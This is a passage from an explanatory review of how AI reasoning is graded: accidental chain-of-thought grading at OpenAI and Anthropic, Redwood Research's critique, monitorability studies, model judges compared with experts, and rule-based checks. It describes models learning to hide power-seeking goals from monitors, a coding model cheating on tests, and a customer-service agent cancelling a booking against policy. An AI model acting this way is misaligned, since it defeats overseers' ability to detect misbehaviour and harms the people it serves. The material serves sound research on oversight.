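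Redwood thinks that a person who inspected 100 random inputs to the reward code would probably have found the 8% error. The chance of missing it would have been 0.92^100, or about 1 in 4,000. The same inspection would have had at most a 1% chance of finding the smaller error. For rare errors, Redwood suggests an automatic test that changes only the chain of thought in an episode and checks whether the reward changes. It guesses that a reliable process would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build. It notes that Anthropic's safety case did not rely much on chains of thought, so protecting them was not a top priority there.

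Redwood's post praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' chains of thought out of the reward. In May, OpenAI disclosed that it hadn't entirely done so. It had built an automated system to check its past training runs, and found that judges had seen the chains of thought of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected judge had graded 1.5% of the training samples. OpenAI concluded that this had probably done little damage to monitorability, meaning how well a monitor can identify what a model is doing, including any misbehaviour.

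### What OpenAI's tests could detect

The share of graded samples matters less than how much the judge's scores depended on the chain. A judge that ignores the chain puts no pressure on it, even if it sees the chain for every sample. OpenAI compared judges that saw the chain with judges that did not. The two kinds agreed about as often as two judges that did not see the chain and had slightly different prompts.

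OpenAI also tracked a monitorability score through the affected stages of training, and it stayed fairly constant. The score comes from *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, which presents a broad set of tests for measuring monitorability. OpenAI also reran the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on the score, but it did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* accepts that OpenAI's tests rule out a large effect, but argues that they could easily miss a small one. For example, if two judges that can't see the chain disagree on 3% of samples just because their prompts differ, the comparison could not reveal that seeing the chain changes the grade in another 1%. OpenAI had shown Redwood a draft and edited it in response to criticism.

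An effect of that size could still matter because the training runs are so long. Redwood guesses that the whole run might have involved ten trillion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. If the judge graded 1.5% of them, and the chain changed its verdict 1% of the time, the affected amount is

$$0.01 \times 0.015 \times 10^{13} = 1.5 \times 10^{9}$$

or 1.5 billion tokens. Redwood thinks it plausible that this exceeds the amount of training in almost all the research on how quickly such pressure damages monitorability. OpenAI knows the real size of the run but treats it as commercially sensitive.

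The calculation assumes that pressure adds up in proportion, so a weak signal over many samples has as much effect as a strong signal over a few. Redwood knows of no strong evidence against this, but some training methods could make a weak signal count for more. The group-relative algorithm described earlier, for example, rescales scores by their spread within the group. If four responses get 8 and a fifth gets 7.9 because of a remark in its chain, the fifth gets a value of −2, the same as if it had scored 0.

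In Redwood's most worrying scenario, 0.1% of the affected samples have a chain of thought in which the model mentions wanting power for itself, and the judge marks down only those samples. They would make up 0.1% of 1.5% of the training samples, or 15 in a million. (The review mistakenly gives a figure ten times higher.) Over a long run, the model could learn to stop mentioning the goal while still having it. The rest of its reasoning would look the same, so the monitorability score would not change.

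OpenAI staff told Redwood that they thought this was unlikely but could not share their reasons. Even in this scenario, the chain of thought would probably reveal an attempt to do something harmful. But developers would lose earlier evidence that the model has bad goals, and a later model trained on its outputs might inherit the problem. Redwood estimates about a 3% chance that the grading suppressed something of this kind.

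OpenAI also graded chains on purpose in experiments. Various properties of the chains did not change, even though all but one experiment had more affected samples than any released model. Redwood finds this compelling for the properties OpenAI measured, such as how confident the chain sounds. But a rare admission might respond to training at a different speed, and Redwood would like OpenAI to test that directly. It also asks OpenAI to report the average difference between scores given with and without the chain, as a share of the total variation in rewards, which would be more informative because it measures the pressure itself.

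Redwood estimates that the investigation removed 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying these models. This estimate is subjective and depends on trusting OpenAI. Redwood says a reader who assumed that OpenAI had chosen its evidence to reassure people would find the case "absolutely not convincing".

### Rewards for the output also reach the chain

Redwood warns against focusing too much on accidents like these, because training can change the chain of thought even when the judge never sees it. The same model writes the chain and the answer, using largely the same internal mechanisms, so if training teaches it to sound reassuring in its answers, it may start to sound reassuring in its chains. Redwood suspects that Anthropic's models write out less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, and that this spillover is a bigger cause of the difference than the accidental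 grading.

Anthropic describes a similar route. Mythos Preview sometimes writes text that resembles its private reasoning in its replies to users, which training does grade. Its training also began with reasoning transcripts from earlier Claude models. Those models had learned from older ones, some of which had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

Experiments suggest that chains of thought can deteriorate even without a judge in the reward. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) trained models in three environments. In two of them, one based on mathematics problems and one on the proof language Lean, a monitor's accuracy fell sharply when the only reward was for the task. Adding a reward from the monitor made its accuracy worse in all three. Keeping the judge out of the reward therefore avoids some of the damage,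 but not all of it.

The chain may also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle* (2026), published in November, found that better base models can do more reasoning without writing anything down. Reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can also give models more control over what their chains contain. The company expects monitoring to get harder as models become more intelligent. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published in December by the British government's AI Security Institute, reported the same trend in tests of unreleased models. Monitors still catch misbehaviour by reading chains, so developers have reason not to speed up this slow decline, even though a supporter of process grading could argue that they will lose the chain's usefulness anyway.

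### Rewarding a chain without judging it

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, think developers can do better than leave the chain alone. They train the model to write chains from which its output is easier to predict. No judge takes part in the training. The model writes several chains and outputs for the same prompt, and the reward for each pair is

$$r = \frac{1}{L}\,\log\frac{p_{\text{own}}}{p_{\text{avg}}}$$

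where $L$ is the output's length in tokens, $p_{\text{own}}$ the probability that the model gives to the output after the chain it came with, and $p_{\text{avg}}$ the average of its probabilities after each of the chains written for that prompt. Suppose there are four chains, and an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain but 0.2 after each of the others. The average is 0.35, so the logarithm is log(0.8/0.35), or about 0.83. If the output were equally likely after all four chains, the reward would be zero, because the chain would add nothing to what the prompt already reveals.

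A model could raise this reward by giving ordinary words a private meaning. The method discourages this by penalising the model for changing which outputs tend to follow a given chain.

The team tried this on a small coding model that had learned to cheat on tests, with its monitor catching only 1.4% of the cheating. After the new training, the monitor caught 37.4%, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Cheating fell from 86.3% of attempts to 26.6%. Rewarding longer chains instead raised detection only to 3.9%. The team also tried the method on a larger model whose chains had lost detail when training shortened them. It recovered a little over half of the lost monitorability on science questions and kept 80% of the reduction in length.

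The monitor missed nearly two thirds of the small model's remaining cheating, and the team does not know whether the gains would last through further training. Still, the results suggest that the rule against rewarding chains is too broad. This reward acts directly on the chain but does not encourage the model to make its reasoning look good to a reader.

### DeepSeek's practical objections

The Chinese company DeepSeek decided against process rewards for reasons that had little to do with monitoring. In *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025), the paper on its best-known reasoning model, the company explains that general reasoning does not divide neatly into steps, and that it is hard to tell whether a given step is right. Models may label steps poorly, and people can't label enough of them. DeepSeek also argues that a model will inevitably learn to exploit a process reward model, so developers have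 to keep retraining the grader, which takes computing power and complicates the system. The company acknowledges that such graders are good at ranking finished answers, and that its own failed attempts don't prove the approach unworkable.

For problems with checkable answers, DeepSeek used an alternative that took fewer resources. It trained a first version, R1-Zero, by rewarding it only for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. Accuracy on a well-known American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This showed that a model could learn to reason well without anyone grading its steps. But R1-Zero's chains were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. Although rewarding only the answer avoids pressuring the model to make its reasoning look good, it also gives the model no incentive to keep that reasoning readable.

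For the finished R1 model, DeepSeek therefore added a reward for the share of words in the right language, which slightly reduced performance. For general questions, it used learned judges. It gave the helpfulness judge only the final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning, but gave the harmlessness judge the chain as well. This makes R1 a poor example of the policy that OpenAI recommended two months later. DeepSeek kept correctness graders away from the chain, but it let a safety grader reward the chain for leaving out harmful content, which is the kind of content that is most important for a monitor to detect.

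Even DeepSeek soon dropped the objection to learned graders. Later in 2025, it trained DeepSeekMath-V2 with the learned verifier described in the previous section, which scores whole proofs and so avoids the problem of defining a step.

### Grading the written solution instead

Supporters of process grading can reply that the worrying 2025 result came from a judge that looked for bad intentions. When a judge checks correctness instead, the simplest way to get full marks for a calculation is usually to do it properly, and working out 10% of $60 involves no bad intentions to hide.

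Korbak and colleagues allow for this reply. They think it plausible, though far from clear, that some kinds of process supervision could make models much safer by shaping how they reason. They write that developers might reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability in exchange for a dramatic improvement in safety. OpenAI also reported in 2025 that light pressure on the chain of thought could make models more capable and better aligned, but warned that developers would struggle to tell when the pressure had become harmful.

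In expert work, however, bad reasoning and bad intentions are often hard to separate. Suppose a model settles on a diagnosis because the user seems to want it, and says so in its chain. A judge of clinical reasoning should penalise that. The penalty can train the model to weigh the evidence properly, but it can also train the model to leave the remark out. Correctness grading can discourage harmless material too. Most errors in long chains occur in lines of thought that never reach the final answer, so a judge that penalised every error would train the model to include fewer of the false starts that show how it reached its answer.

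One compromise is to grade a separate text written for a reader. The model first reasons in private, and nothing it writes there affects a judge's score, though monitors could still read it. The model then writes its solution, which the judge grades step by step. DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier grades proofs of this kind. For the metformin question, the model would write a justification for the doctor, and the judge would fail it for the claim about kidney damage.

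Grading a written solution instead of the chain removes the direct incentive to tidy up the chain, and it gives the reader an explanation that a judge has checked. It doesn't reduce spillover, because the grade still trains the model that writes both texts. A demanding judge of written solutions might even cause more spillover than a simple check of the final answer, because a written solution resembles the chain much more closely than a final answer does. None of the experiments described here compares the two methods.

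The compromise also loses some of the expected benefit of process grading, because a model can learn to write a sound justification that had little to do with how it chose its answer. This hardly matters for a proof, which is valid however its author found it. It matters more for medical advice. A doctor can check whether the stated reasons support stopping metformin for this patient, but if the model still relies on the false claim in its unstated reasoning, it may give the next patient bad advice. Grading the solution therefore works best when people only need to judge the argument itself, not predict how the model will reason about the next case.

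Developers can look for such mismatches by having a judge compare the private chain with the solution and report the result to people, without adding it to the reward. Even then, Korbak and colleagues warn that developers who keep changing the training until the judge reports fewer problems may select for models whose chains merely look clean. Anthropic tries to limit this by using monitors to find a problem, a separate test to recreate it so that staff can try out remedies, and data from a third source to correct the model. The monitors' scores never reach the reward, but their findings still determine which problems get fixed.

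## The case that model judges can stand in for experts

Experts would be the obvious choice to grade a model's private chain of thought or its written solution accurately, but they are slow and expensive, and they often disagree. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for German law, cites a 2024 study by Hufeld in which 23 graders marked the same 15 beginners' exams. On a scale from 0 to 18, the highest and lowest grades for the same answer were 6.47 points apart on average.

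People who want model judges to stand in for experts therefore require only that a judge agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other, since nobody could ask more of an additional expert. They think a good rubric or a few expert-scored examples will usually bring a judge to that level.

### From a rubric to a score

For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 legal and finance professionals wrote 1,100 questions like those they meet at work. Each question has a rubric of 10 to 30 criteria, a design that follows OpenAI's medical benchmark HealthBench. Each criterion is a statement about the response that is either true or false, and has a weight between −10 and 10, with negative weights penalising faults.

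One question comes from a defence lawyer in New Hampshire. A police officer searched a client's house without a warrant, and the client filmed the officer on a phone. The client now faces a felony wiretapping charge because the video has sound, and the lawyer wants to know how to fight it before trial. Under one criterion, a response earns 8 points if it recognises a state supreme court ruling that wiretapping requires a knowing intent to break the wiretapping law.

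Suppose a model's response says the prosecution must show the client knew the recording was illegal. The judge model grades the relevant criterion separately, marking it true for 8 points or false for none. A lenient judge might mark it true because the response states the law correctly, while a strict one might mark it false because the response never mentions the court's ruling. Two lawyers could disagree in the same way.

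The judge repeats this for every criterion. The score is the sum of the weights of the criteria that are true, divided by the sum of all the positive weights:

$$s = \frac{\sum_i w_i I_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$ and $I_i$ is 1 if the judge marks it true and 0 if not. Take five criteria from the New Hampshire rubric. They give 10 points for citing the leading federal case on filming the police, 10 for stating the right to film them, 8 for the intent ruling and 3 for a remark about civil damages, with a penalty of, say, 5 for bringing in a case that the rubric's author thought a mistake to mention. A response that states the right to film, gets the credit for intent and mentions the wrong case scores (10 + 8 − 5)/31, or 0.42. With the strict judge it scores 5/31, or 0.16.

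A rubric can also distort the score. This one gives 8 points for saying that the officer could not expect privacy in the driveway, 8 for saying the same about the house, and 8 for saying it about both places in connection with the state's consent rule. Even if the judge grades all three criteria correctly, a response can collect 24 points by making this one argument thoroughly, although the instructions to authors ruled out redundant criteria.

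### Agreement in law, medicine and chemistry

To choose a judge, Akyürek and colleagues had two experts and several models grade responses to 101 of the tasks, criterion by criterion. GPT-4.1 and the small reasoning model o4-mini each reached an average kappa of about 0.60 with the experts, while the experts reached 0.59 with each other. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 0.54. The experts scored slightly higher on macro F1, with 0.81 against 0.80 for GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. The differences between the experts and these two models are too small to matter, so it is fair to call the result a tie.

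The comparison is also fairer than most, because the team measured each judge against one expert at a time. Many studies compare the judge with the experts' average score, which is more accurate than any one expert's. If two experts' scores correlate at 0.60 and their errors are independent, an equally good third expert's scores would correlate at 0.67 with their average. A judge that reaches 0.67 has therefore only matched an expert, even though 0.67 is higher than the correlation between the two experts.

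Still, the experts had already decided what a good answer contains, and other experts who reviewed their criteria endorsed 93.9% of them. The judge only had to recognise whether each item was there, which takes some legal knowledge but much less than choosing the items.

*Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can write a grading rubric as well as apply one. The researchers work with Canvas Medical, which funded the study and whose software turns recorded consultations into chart notes. For each of 823 cases, two clinicians each wrote a rubric and OpenAI's o3 wrote a third. A clinician's rubric cost about $29.50 and o3's about two cents. A model then used all three rubrics to score ten notes per case from each of seven versions of the software.

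The team compared the resulting rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For the first four versions, the two clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other more (0.47 to 0.57) than o3's rubric agreed with theirs (0.34 to 0.44). For the last three versions, o3's rubric agreed with the clinicians' rubrics (0.42 to 0.46) at least as well as theirs agreed with each other (0.38 to 0.43).

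Shah and colleagues attribute this partly to better model-written rubrics. But o3 wrote only one rubric per case, and the team used it for every version, so the rubrics can't have improved. The notes did improve, with their median score rising from about 84% to 95%. That made them harder to tell apart and, as the team acknowledges, lowered the agreement between clinicians.

A model did all the scoring with these rubrics, so the study compares rubric writers rather than graders. Each clinician also picked the best and worst of several notes, and the team kept their rubric only if the model, using it, scored the best note above the worst in every run. Nearly half of the clinicians' 5,797 rubrics failed this test. The study gives good reason to let models draft rubrics for ranking notes, but it measured how faithfully the notes recorded a consultation, which is a very different task from judging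 a diagnosis.

The closest evidence on reasoning traces comes from chemistry. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller (2026) gave ten models five rounds of experiments to work out which of 20 mechanisms explained how a catalyst drove a simulated reaction. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 then scored the ten models' traces from 0 to 2 on each of four steps, including whether the next experiment would separate the rival explanations and whether the model predicted what each explanation implied.

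One trace proposed starving the reaction of its starting material, because one of the suspected mechanisms would then stall while the others kept going. It got full marks. Another trace on the same system had narrowed the mechanisms down just as well, but proposed adding some of the product, which had little bearing on how the mechanisms differed. It got 1 out of 2 for the design.

Two researchers with chemistry training scored 60 of the traces, six from each model, on these two steps. The team then compared the ten models' average scores. On predictions, the judges' ranking of the models correlated at 0.86 with one expert's and 0.92 with the other's, close to the 0.94 between the experts. On experimental design, the correlations were 0.82 and 0.58, and the confidence interval for the second ran from −0.12 to 0.88. These judges can apparently distinguish which models make sharp predictions.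 But the correlations compare only ten averages, so they don't establish that a judge's grade for any single trace is right.

### A judge tuned on physicians' scores

*Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough attempt to replace expert graders. It gathers 9,217 scores from seven earlier studies into a dataset called GRAND-ROUNDS. Eleven physicians scored answers from 160 clinicians and nine models, covering diagnosis, treatment decisions and consultation notes.

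The team first had three leading models score the same answers using the published rubrics. The models disagreed with the physicians and with each other. On a set of diagnostic cases with a 19-point rubric, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the physicians both gave an average of 74%, while GPT-5 gave 59% and Claude Opus 4.6 gave 57%. For identical answers, a study with Claude as the judge would therefore report a score 17 percentage points lower than one with Gemini.

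A user also could not correct for this by learning which judge is strict, because that changed with the type of case. Claude was the harshest of the three judges on difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, with an average of 71% against the physicians' 88%, but the most lenient on emergency cases, with 82% against 78%.

Buckley and colleagues then trained their own judge, PrecepTron, from Qwen3-32B, an open 32-billion-parameter model. They trained a small set of extra weights for each rubric without changing the model's original weights. Each task had only 2 to 46 training cases, but each case came with many scored answers. For the 19-point rubric, two cases supplied 93 scored answers.

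Most answers had high scores, so a judge could do fairly well by giving high scores to everything. To prevent this, the team repeated examples with rarer scores up to five times. Without this repetition, the judge's kappa on consultation notes fell from 0.72 to 0.51, although the share of scores close to the physicians' barely changed.

The table shows how often each grader's score differed from the physicians' score by no more than one point on the two diagnosis tasks, which are scored from 0 to 5, and by no more than 10% of the maximum score on the others. The figures in brackets are weighted kappas, which count large disagreements more heavily than small ones.

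| Task | Two physicians | Best leading model | Qwen3-32B before tuning | PrecepTron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, published hard cases | 92% (0.68) | GPT-5, 87% (0.65) | 82% (0.55) | 92% (0.71) |
| Diagnostic reasoning, 19-point rubric | 67% (0.92) | Gemini, 68% (0.80) | 46% (0.62) | 61% (0.80) |
| Treatment decisions | 95% (0.90) | Claude, 84% (0.88) | 72% (0.75) | 80% (0.78) |
| Consultation notes | 77% (0.83) | Claude, 82% (0.81) | 76% (0.54) | 81% (0.80) |
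| Diagnosis, emergency cases | 88% (0.66) | Claude, 91% (0.77) | 87% (0.68) | 91% (0.60) |

Tuning brought the judge closer to the physicians on all five tasks by the first measure, and PrecepTron matched or beat the agreement between physicians on three of them. It fell short on the 19-point rubric and, by a wide margin, on treatment decisions. Measured by kappa, however, PrecepTron beat the agreement between physicians only on the published hard cases, and tuning lowered its agreement with physicians on emergency cases.

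The physicians also faced a slightly harder test, because they were compared with one another, while the judges were compared with an agreed or averaged score where there was one. The team had so few cases for two of the tasks that, after training, it tested PrecepTron on only four cases for diagnostic reasoning and three for treatment decisions.

PrecepTron offers a stable and cheap way to imitate the scoring of a particular panel of physicians. It runs on a single graphics card, so a hospital can use it without sending patient data elsewhere. Buckley and colleagues used it to rescore the answers from five published studies, and it reproduced the studies' main findings, including one that GPT-4 did as well as or better than physicians who used conventional resources. This helps researchers who want to compare a new model with old results. As the team acknowledges, the agreement doesn't confirm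 that the original physician graders were right, because the judge learned to score as they did.

### Testing whether a judge can replace an expert

None of these figures shows how much agreement is enough. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a yes-or-no test, which requires at least three people to have graded the same 50 to 100 items.

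The test leaves out one expert at a time. For each item, it checks whether the judge's grade or the left-out expert's grade is closer to the grades of the remaining experts. A tie counts in favour of both. Let $\rho_J$ be the share of items on which the judge is at least as close, and $\rho_E$ the share on which the expert is. The judge beats that expert if the data show with statistical confidence that

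$$\rho_J > \rho_E - \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the judge being cheaper. After repeating this for every expert and correcting for the number of comparisons, the judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

Suppose the judge and one expert tie on 70 items out of 100, the judge is closer on 14 and the expert is closer on 16. Then $\rho_J$ is 84% and $\rho_E$ is 86%. With an allowance of 15 percentage points, $\rho_J$ only has to be significantly above 71%, and it is (p ≈ 0.01, before the correction). The judge therefore counts as beating this expert, even though the expert was closer slightly more often. Passing the test means the judge is not much worse than the experts it would replace, and whoever runs the test decides how much worse is acceptable. Calderon and colleagues suggest requiring the judge to beat more than half of the experts when the stakes are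 high.

In the first trials of the original test, at least one combination of model and prompt passed on nine of ten datasets. This is a best-case figure, since the trials covered six models and four ways of prompting. A later version, *AltRA-Test* (2026), works when different people have graded different items. It replaces one member of a panel with the model judge and checks that the panel's agreement does not drop noticeably. Models passed in about half of the set-ups tested, and the result depended mainly on the task.

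Nagl and colleagues applied the original test to German law, where students learn to write out the whole argument in a fixed order, stating the rule, defining its terms, applying them to the facts and only then concluding. The judge compares each solution with a reference solution and scores ten aspects, for a total of 100 points. To check the judge, the team collected three blind reviews of each of 45 solutions, some written by people and some by models, from a pool of five reviewers.

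The main judge, GPT-5.4-mini, looked good on the usual measures. Its kappa with the reviewers on whether a solution passed was 0.60, and its average score was within 0.01 points of theirs. On a typical solution it was off by 10.8 points, but the reviewers' own highest and lowest scores were 23.9 points apart.

On solutions written by people, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.7 each beat three of the five reviewers, which was enough to pass the test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each beat two, and the two open models beat at most one. All six judges did worse on solutions written by models, where GPT-5.4-mini beat none of the reviewers. The team got the same split when it used the grade from each task's author as the standard, with an allowance of 20 points. The team calls this larger allowance stricter, but a larger allowance makes the test easier to pass.

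The samples were too small to settle the question either way. Each reviewer had scored only 7 to 21 solutions, far fewer than the test requires, so even a good judge could easily fail. The confidence interval for the share of reviewers that GPT-5.4-mini beat ran from 15% to 95%. But GPT-5.4-mini's correlation with the reviewers was also lower on model-written solutions, at 0.64 against 0.76, so a lack of data probably doesn't explain the whole drop. This is a problem for the case for model judges, because people mostly want to use them to grade models.

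### Which improvements help

Dev and colleagues, at the research organisation RAND, reported a gain of 9 to 25 percentage points over baseline judges when using a single plain rubric. The baseline judges also used a single plain rubric but were weaker models, so the gain shows the value of a stronger model. The evidence about methods comes from comparing them within the same model.

When GPT-4.1 graded attempts to elicit harmful output, its average error with the plain rubric was 10% of the scale. The error rose to 24% when Dev and colleagues split the rubric into weighted sub-criteria, 44% when another model rewrote it in more detail, and 47% when a program searched for the best prompt. On school essays, the plain, split and rewritten rubrics all had errors of 13% to 14%, and only the automatic search did worse. The program had tuned its prompts on examples that models had written and scored,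 and the researchers suspect that these were not similar enough to the real ones.

They also found that a current model with a plain rubric easily beat Prometheus, a judge tuned for grading. This can be consistent with the PrecepTron result because the two judges were tuned differently. Prometheus was trained to grade in general and started from a much older model, while PrecepTron was trained on how particular physicians scored a particular task, which a published rubric often leaves out.

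When Buckley and colleagues put five scored examples in Qwen3-32B's prompt, its agreement on consultation notes fell from 76% to 67%. An automatically optimised prompt, this time based on real physician scores, lowered agreement on treatment decisions from 72% to 63%. Calderon and colleagues, however, found that examples in the prompt generally helped. Examples are easy enough to try, provided that someone checks the result against held-out expert scores. The PrecepTron team tried these prompting methods only on the smaller open model, so a leading model with good examples might still do as well as a tuned one.

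Whether it is better to grade criteria together or one at a time depends partly on the judge. In the RAND tests on biology answers, separate grading cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 26% to 16%, while GPT-4.1 did slightly better with all the criteria in one prompt. A long list might also change how strictly a judge applies each criterion. If so, adding criteria to a rubric would change the grades on the old ones, and scores from short and long rubrics would not be comparable. *PRBench* avoids this risk by giving the judge one criterion at a time, though this takes many more calls to the model.

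### What parity on average leaves out

A model judge that agrees with experts as well as they agree with each other may still make different kinds of mistakes. One physician may be strict about differential diagnoses and another about treatment, so their biases partly cancel out across a panel. A single judge, such as Claude, which was too harsh by 17 points on the published cases, brings the same bias to every grade. Buckley and colleagues found no sign that the leading judges favoured their own models' answers, but a judge can have many other biases.

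The kappa of 0.60 in law and finance also gives equal weight to thousands of grades, so a disagreement over a 3-point remark about damages counts as much as one over a 10-point criterion that the whole answer depends on. A judge could match the experts overall and still be worse than them at grading the few criteria that concern dangerous advice or an invented precedent. To rule that out, researchers would have to report agreement separately for the most important criteria and for those with negative weights.

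Comparing a model judge's grades with a doctor's misses errors that the rubric doesn't penalize. If a model adds the false claim about kidney damage to an answer that meets every criterion in the metformin rubric from the first section, a doctor and a judge who both follow the rubric will agree on full marks. The rubrics in the study by Shah and colleagues had only positive weights, so a false statement could lower a note's score only by keeping it from earning points under some criterion.

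A rubric can also reward something other than good reasoning. Buckley and colleagues gave GPT-5 only the opening words of medical cases and had PrecepTron grade its answers. On all four diagnostic reasoning cases they tested, GPT-5 earned at least 80% of the points after seeing 50 tokens or fewer. One opening described a 65-year-old man with a "lack of stamina" since his wife's death and some weight loss. GPT-5 suggested depression, a hidden cancer (most likely of the colon) or heart failure. The man had multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. GPT-5's list was a sensible first guess, and the rubric gives credit for sensible reasoning even when the diagnosis is wrong. But GPT-5 had not yet seen most of the evidence, so the points can't reflect how well it would weigh that evidence or revise its diagnosis. The team suspects that the rubrics reward good guesses. If so, a judge that applies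 them as physicians do will reward the same guesses.

Kuroki and colleagues found a similar gap in chemistry. When they told nine models explicitly to follow the four reasoning steps, the judges' average scores for predictions rose for all nine, but the models did not become measurably better at identifying the mechanism. Their accuracy changed by between −5.5 and +4.5 percentage points, and every confidence interval included zero. Predictions were the step on which the judges had agreed best with the experts.

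## The case for checking by rule or formal proof

Some researchers want a program to check everything it can, with a judge's opinion used only for what remains. A program that looks up a dose or repeats a calculation returns the same result however fluent the surrounding text is. A judge that learned from much the same text as the graded model may also make the same mistakes, such as getting a dose wrong, whereas a program reads the dose from the prescribing guidance. *VeriGate* (2026) similarly argues that, in training, a trustworthy check of the final answer is harder to game than a learned process reward model.

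But a program checks only what someone has written it to check. In the coat problem, the arithmetic in all four steps is right, because 10% of $80 is $8. The mistake was taxing the original price, so a program that only redoes the arithmetic would pass every step.

### Rewarding claims that a program can check

In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) call their method verifiable process supervision. They developed it on chess because many claims about a position can be checked against the rules, and the chess program Stockfish can evaluate most of the others.

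Small language models were first trained on 10,000 example chess analyses in a fixed format. For each candidate move, the model has to state whether the move captures a piece, gives check or forces mate, how large an advantage it brings, how likely it is to win, and the likely continuation. During reinforcement learning, a parser finds these claims by their wording, and a program checks them against the rules of chess or Stockfish's analysis. The program also checks whether the model chose the move it had rated most likely to win.

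Each kind of claim $k$ gets a score $r_k$ between 0 and 1, and the total reward is

$$R = R_{\text{form}} + R_{\text{acc}} + \lambda \sum_k w_k r_k$$

where $R_{\text{form}}$ rewards the required format, $R_{\text{acc}}$ rewards the chosen move, $w_k$ is the weight of each kind of claim and $\lambda$ sets how much the reasoning counts. A stated chance of winning earns full credit if it is within 0.1 percentage points of Stockfish's figure, and credit falls steadily to zero at 10 points. If the model says 87% and Stockfish says 82%, the claim therefore earns about 0.5.

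The weights sum to 1 and shift during training towards whatever the model does worst. The models soon learned to recognise a check, so that claim's weight fell from one seventh to the minimum of 0.05 within 20 training steps. The weight for predicting the continuation rose to 0.24.

The table gives the share of correct answers and, in brackets, how often the answer matched the model's written reasoning. Kim and colleagues also tried the method on grade-school mathematics, where the program checks the arithmetic.

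| Task and model | Format training only | Then reward for answers | Then reward for answers and claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, Qwen3-8B | 21.2% (96.1%) | 53.4% (72.1%) | 53.6% (97.8%) |
| Chess, R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 21.5% (97.8%) | 54.1% (31.2%) | 54.5% (98.5%) |
| School mathematics, Qwen3-0.6B | 44.6% (82.1%) | 76.0% (62.1%) | 76.3% (88.9%) |

Rewarding answers alone made the models much better at the tasks but made their reasoning worse. After this training, the Llama model's choice contradicted its own analysis in nearly 70% of chess positions. Adding the reward for claims improved the reasoning without making the answers less accurate. In mathematics, the share of correct calculations rose from 65.8% to 90.5%.

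However, the reward for claims hardly increased the number of right answers. The Llama model played almost equally well whether or not its move followed from its analysis, which suggests that the written analysis had little to do with how it chose its move. The extra reward may have taught it to choose by analysing, or only to write an analysis that fits the choice. The measures in the table can't distinguish between these two possibilities. They are also close to what the reward was given for, so some improvement was to be expected.

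Kim and colleagues therefore also compared the method with using GPT-4o-mini as a judge, rewarding each trace for relevance, completeness, clarity and fluency. Two other models then graded the results out of 5. GPT-4o gave the model trained on checked claims an average of 3.42 and the one trained on the judge's scores 2.25, and Gemini 3 Flash gave them 3.50 and 2.65. The model trained on the judge's scores often wrote as if thinking out loud and questioning itself, a style that GPT-4o-mini may have mistaken for careful reasoning. The judge also added about 25% to the training time, compared with about 3% for the program. However, the quality comparison itself relies on model judges, and GPT-4o-mini is a weak judge by current standards.

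The method optimizes the chain of thought directly, which OpenAI advises against. The model has less incentive to hide anything than it would under a judge, because a missing claim scores zero. But the method checks only the claims on the list, so the model loses nothing by leaving out any other consideration that influenced its move.

### A rule and a judge on the same records

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compares a judge with mechanical checks on tau2-bench, a benchmark in which a model acts as a customer-service agent for an airline or a shop. The agent talks to a simulated customer and can look up and change records. In one case, a customer asks to cancel a reservation that is non-cancellable under the airline's policy. The agent cancels it anyway, and the conversation ends politely. The judge, which reads the conversation and the log of the agent's actions, passes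 the episode, but the benchmark's scoring fails it because the final database differs from the one in the answer key.

Across 2,160 episodes, the judge, GPT-4.1-mini, gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it graded an episode twice, but it agreed with the benchmark's scoring in only 56.2% of episodes. In nearly all the disagreements, the judge was the more lenient grader. It passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that the benchmark failed.

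Im also tested a rule that checks only whether the task called for a change to the records and whether the agent made one. An episode fails if the two don't match. To find out which grader was right, Im and a colleague labelled 120 episodes by hand. The agent had made a forbidden change in 11 of them. The rule caught all 11, while the judge passed 10 or 11 of them, depending on the set-up. Giving the judge the policy document or the whole transcript did not help.

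A newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was a better judge. The table compares it with the rule and the benchmark's scoring on the same 120 episodes. The middle column counts every wrong decision about changing the records, such as failing to make a change or making the wrong one.

| Grader | Forbidden changes caught (of 11) | All wrong decisions caught (of 53) | Fully correct episodes failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
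| GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy | 5 | 34 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 11 | 51 | 40 |
| Two-question rule | 11 | 24 | 2 |
| Benchmark's scoring | 11 | 40 | 9 |

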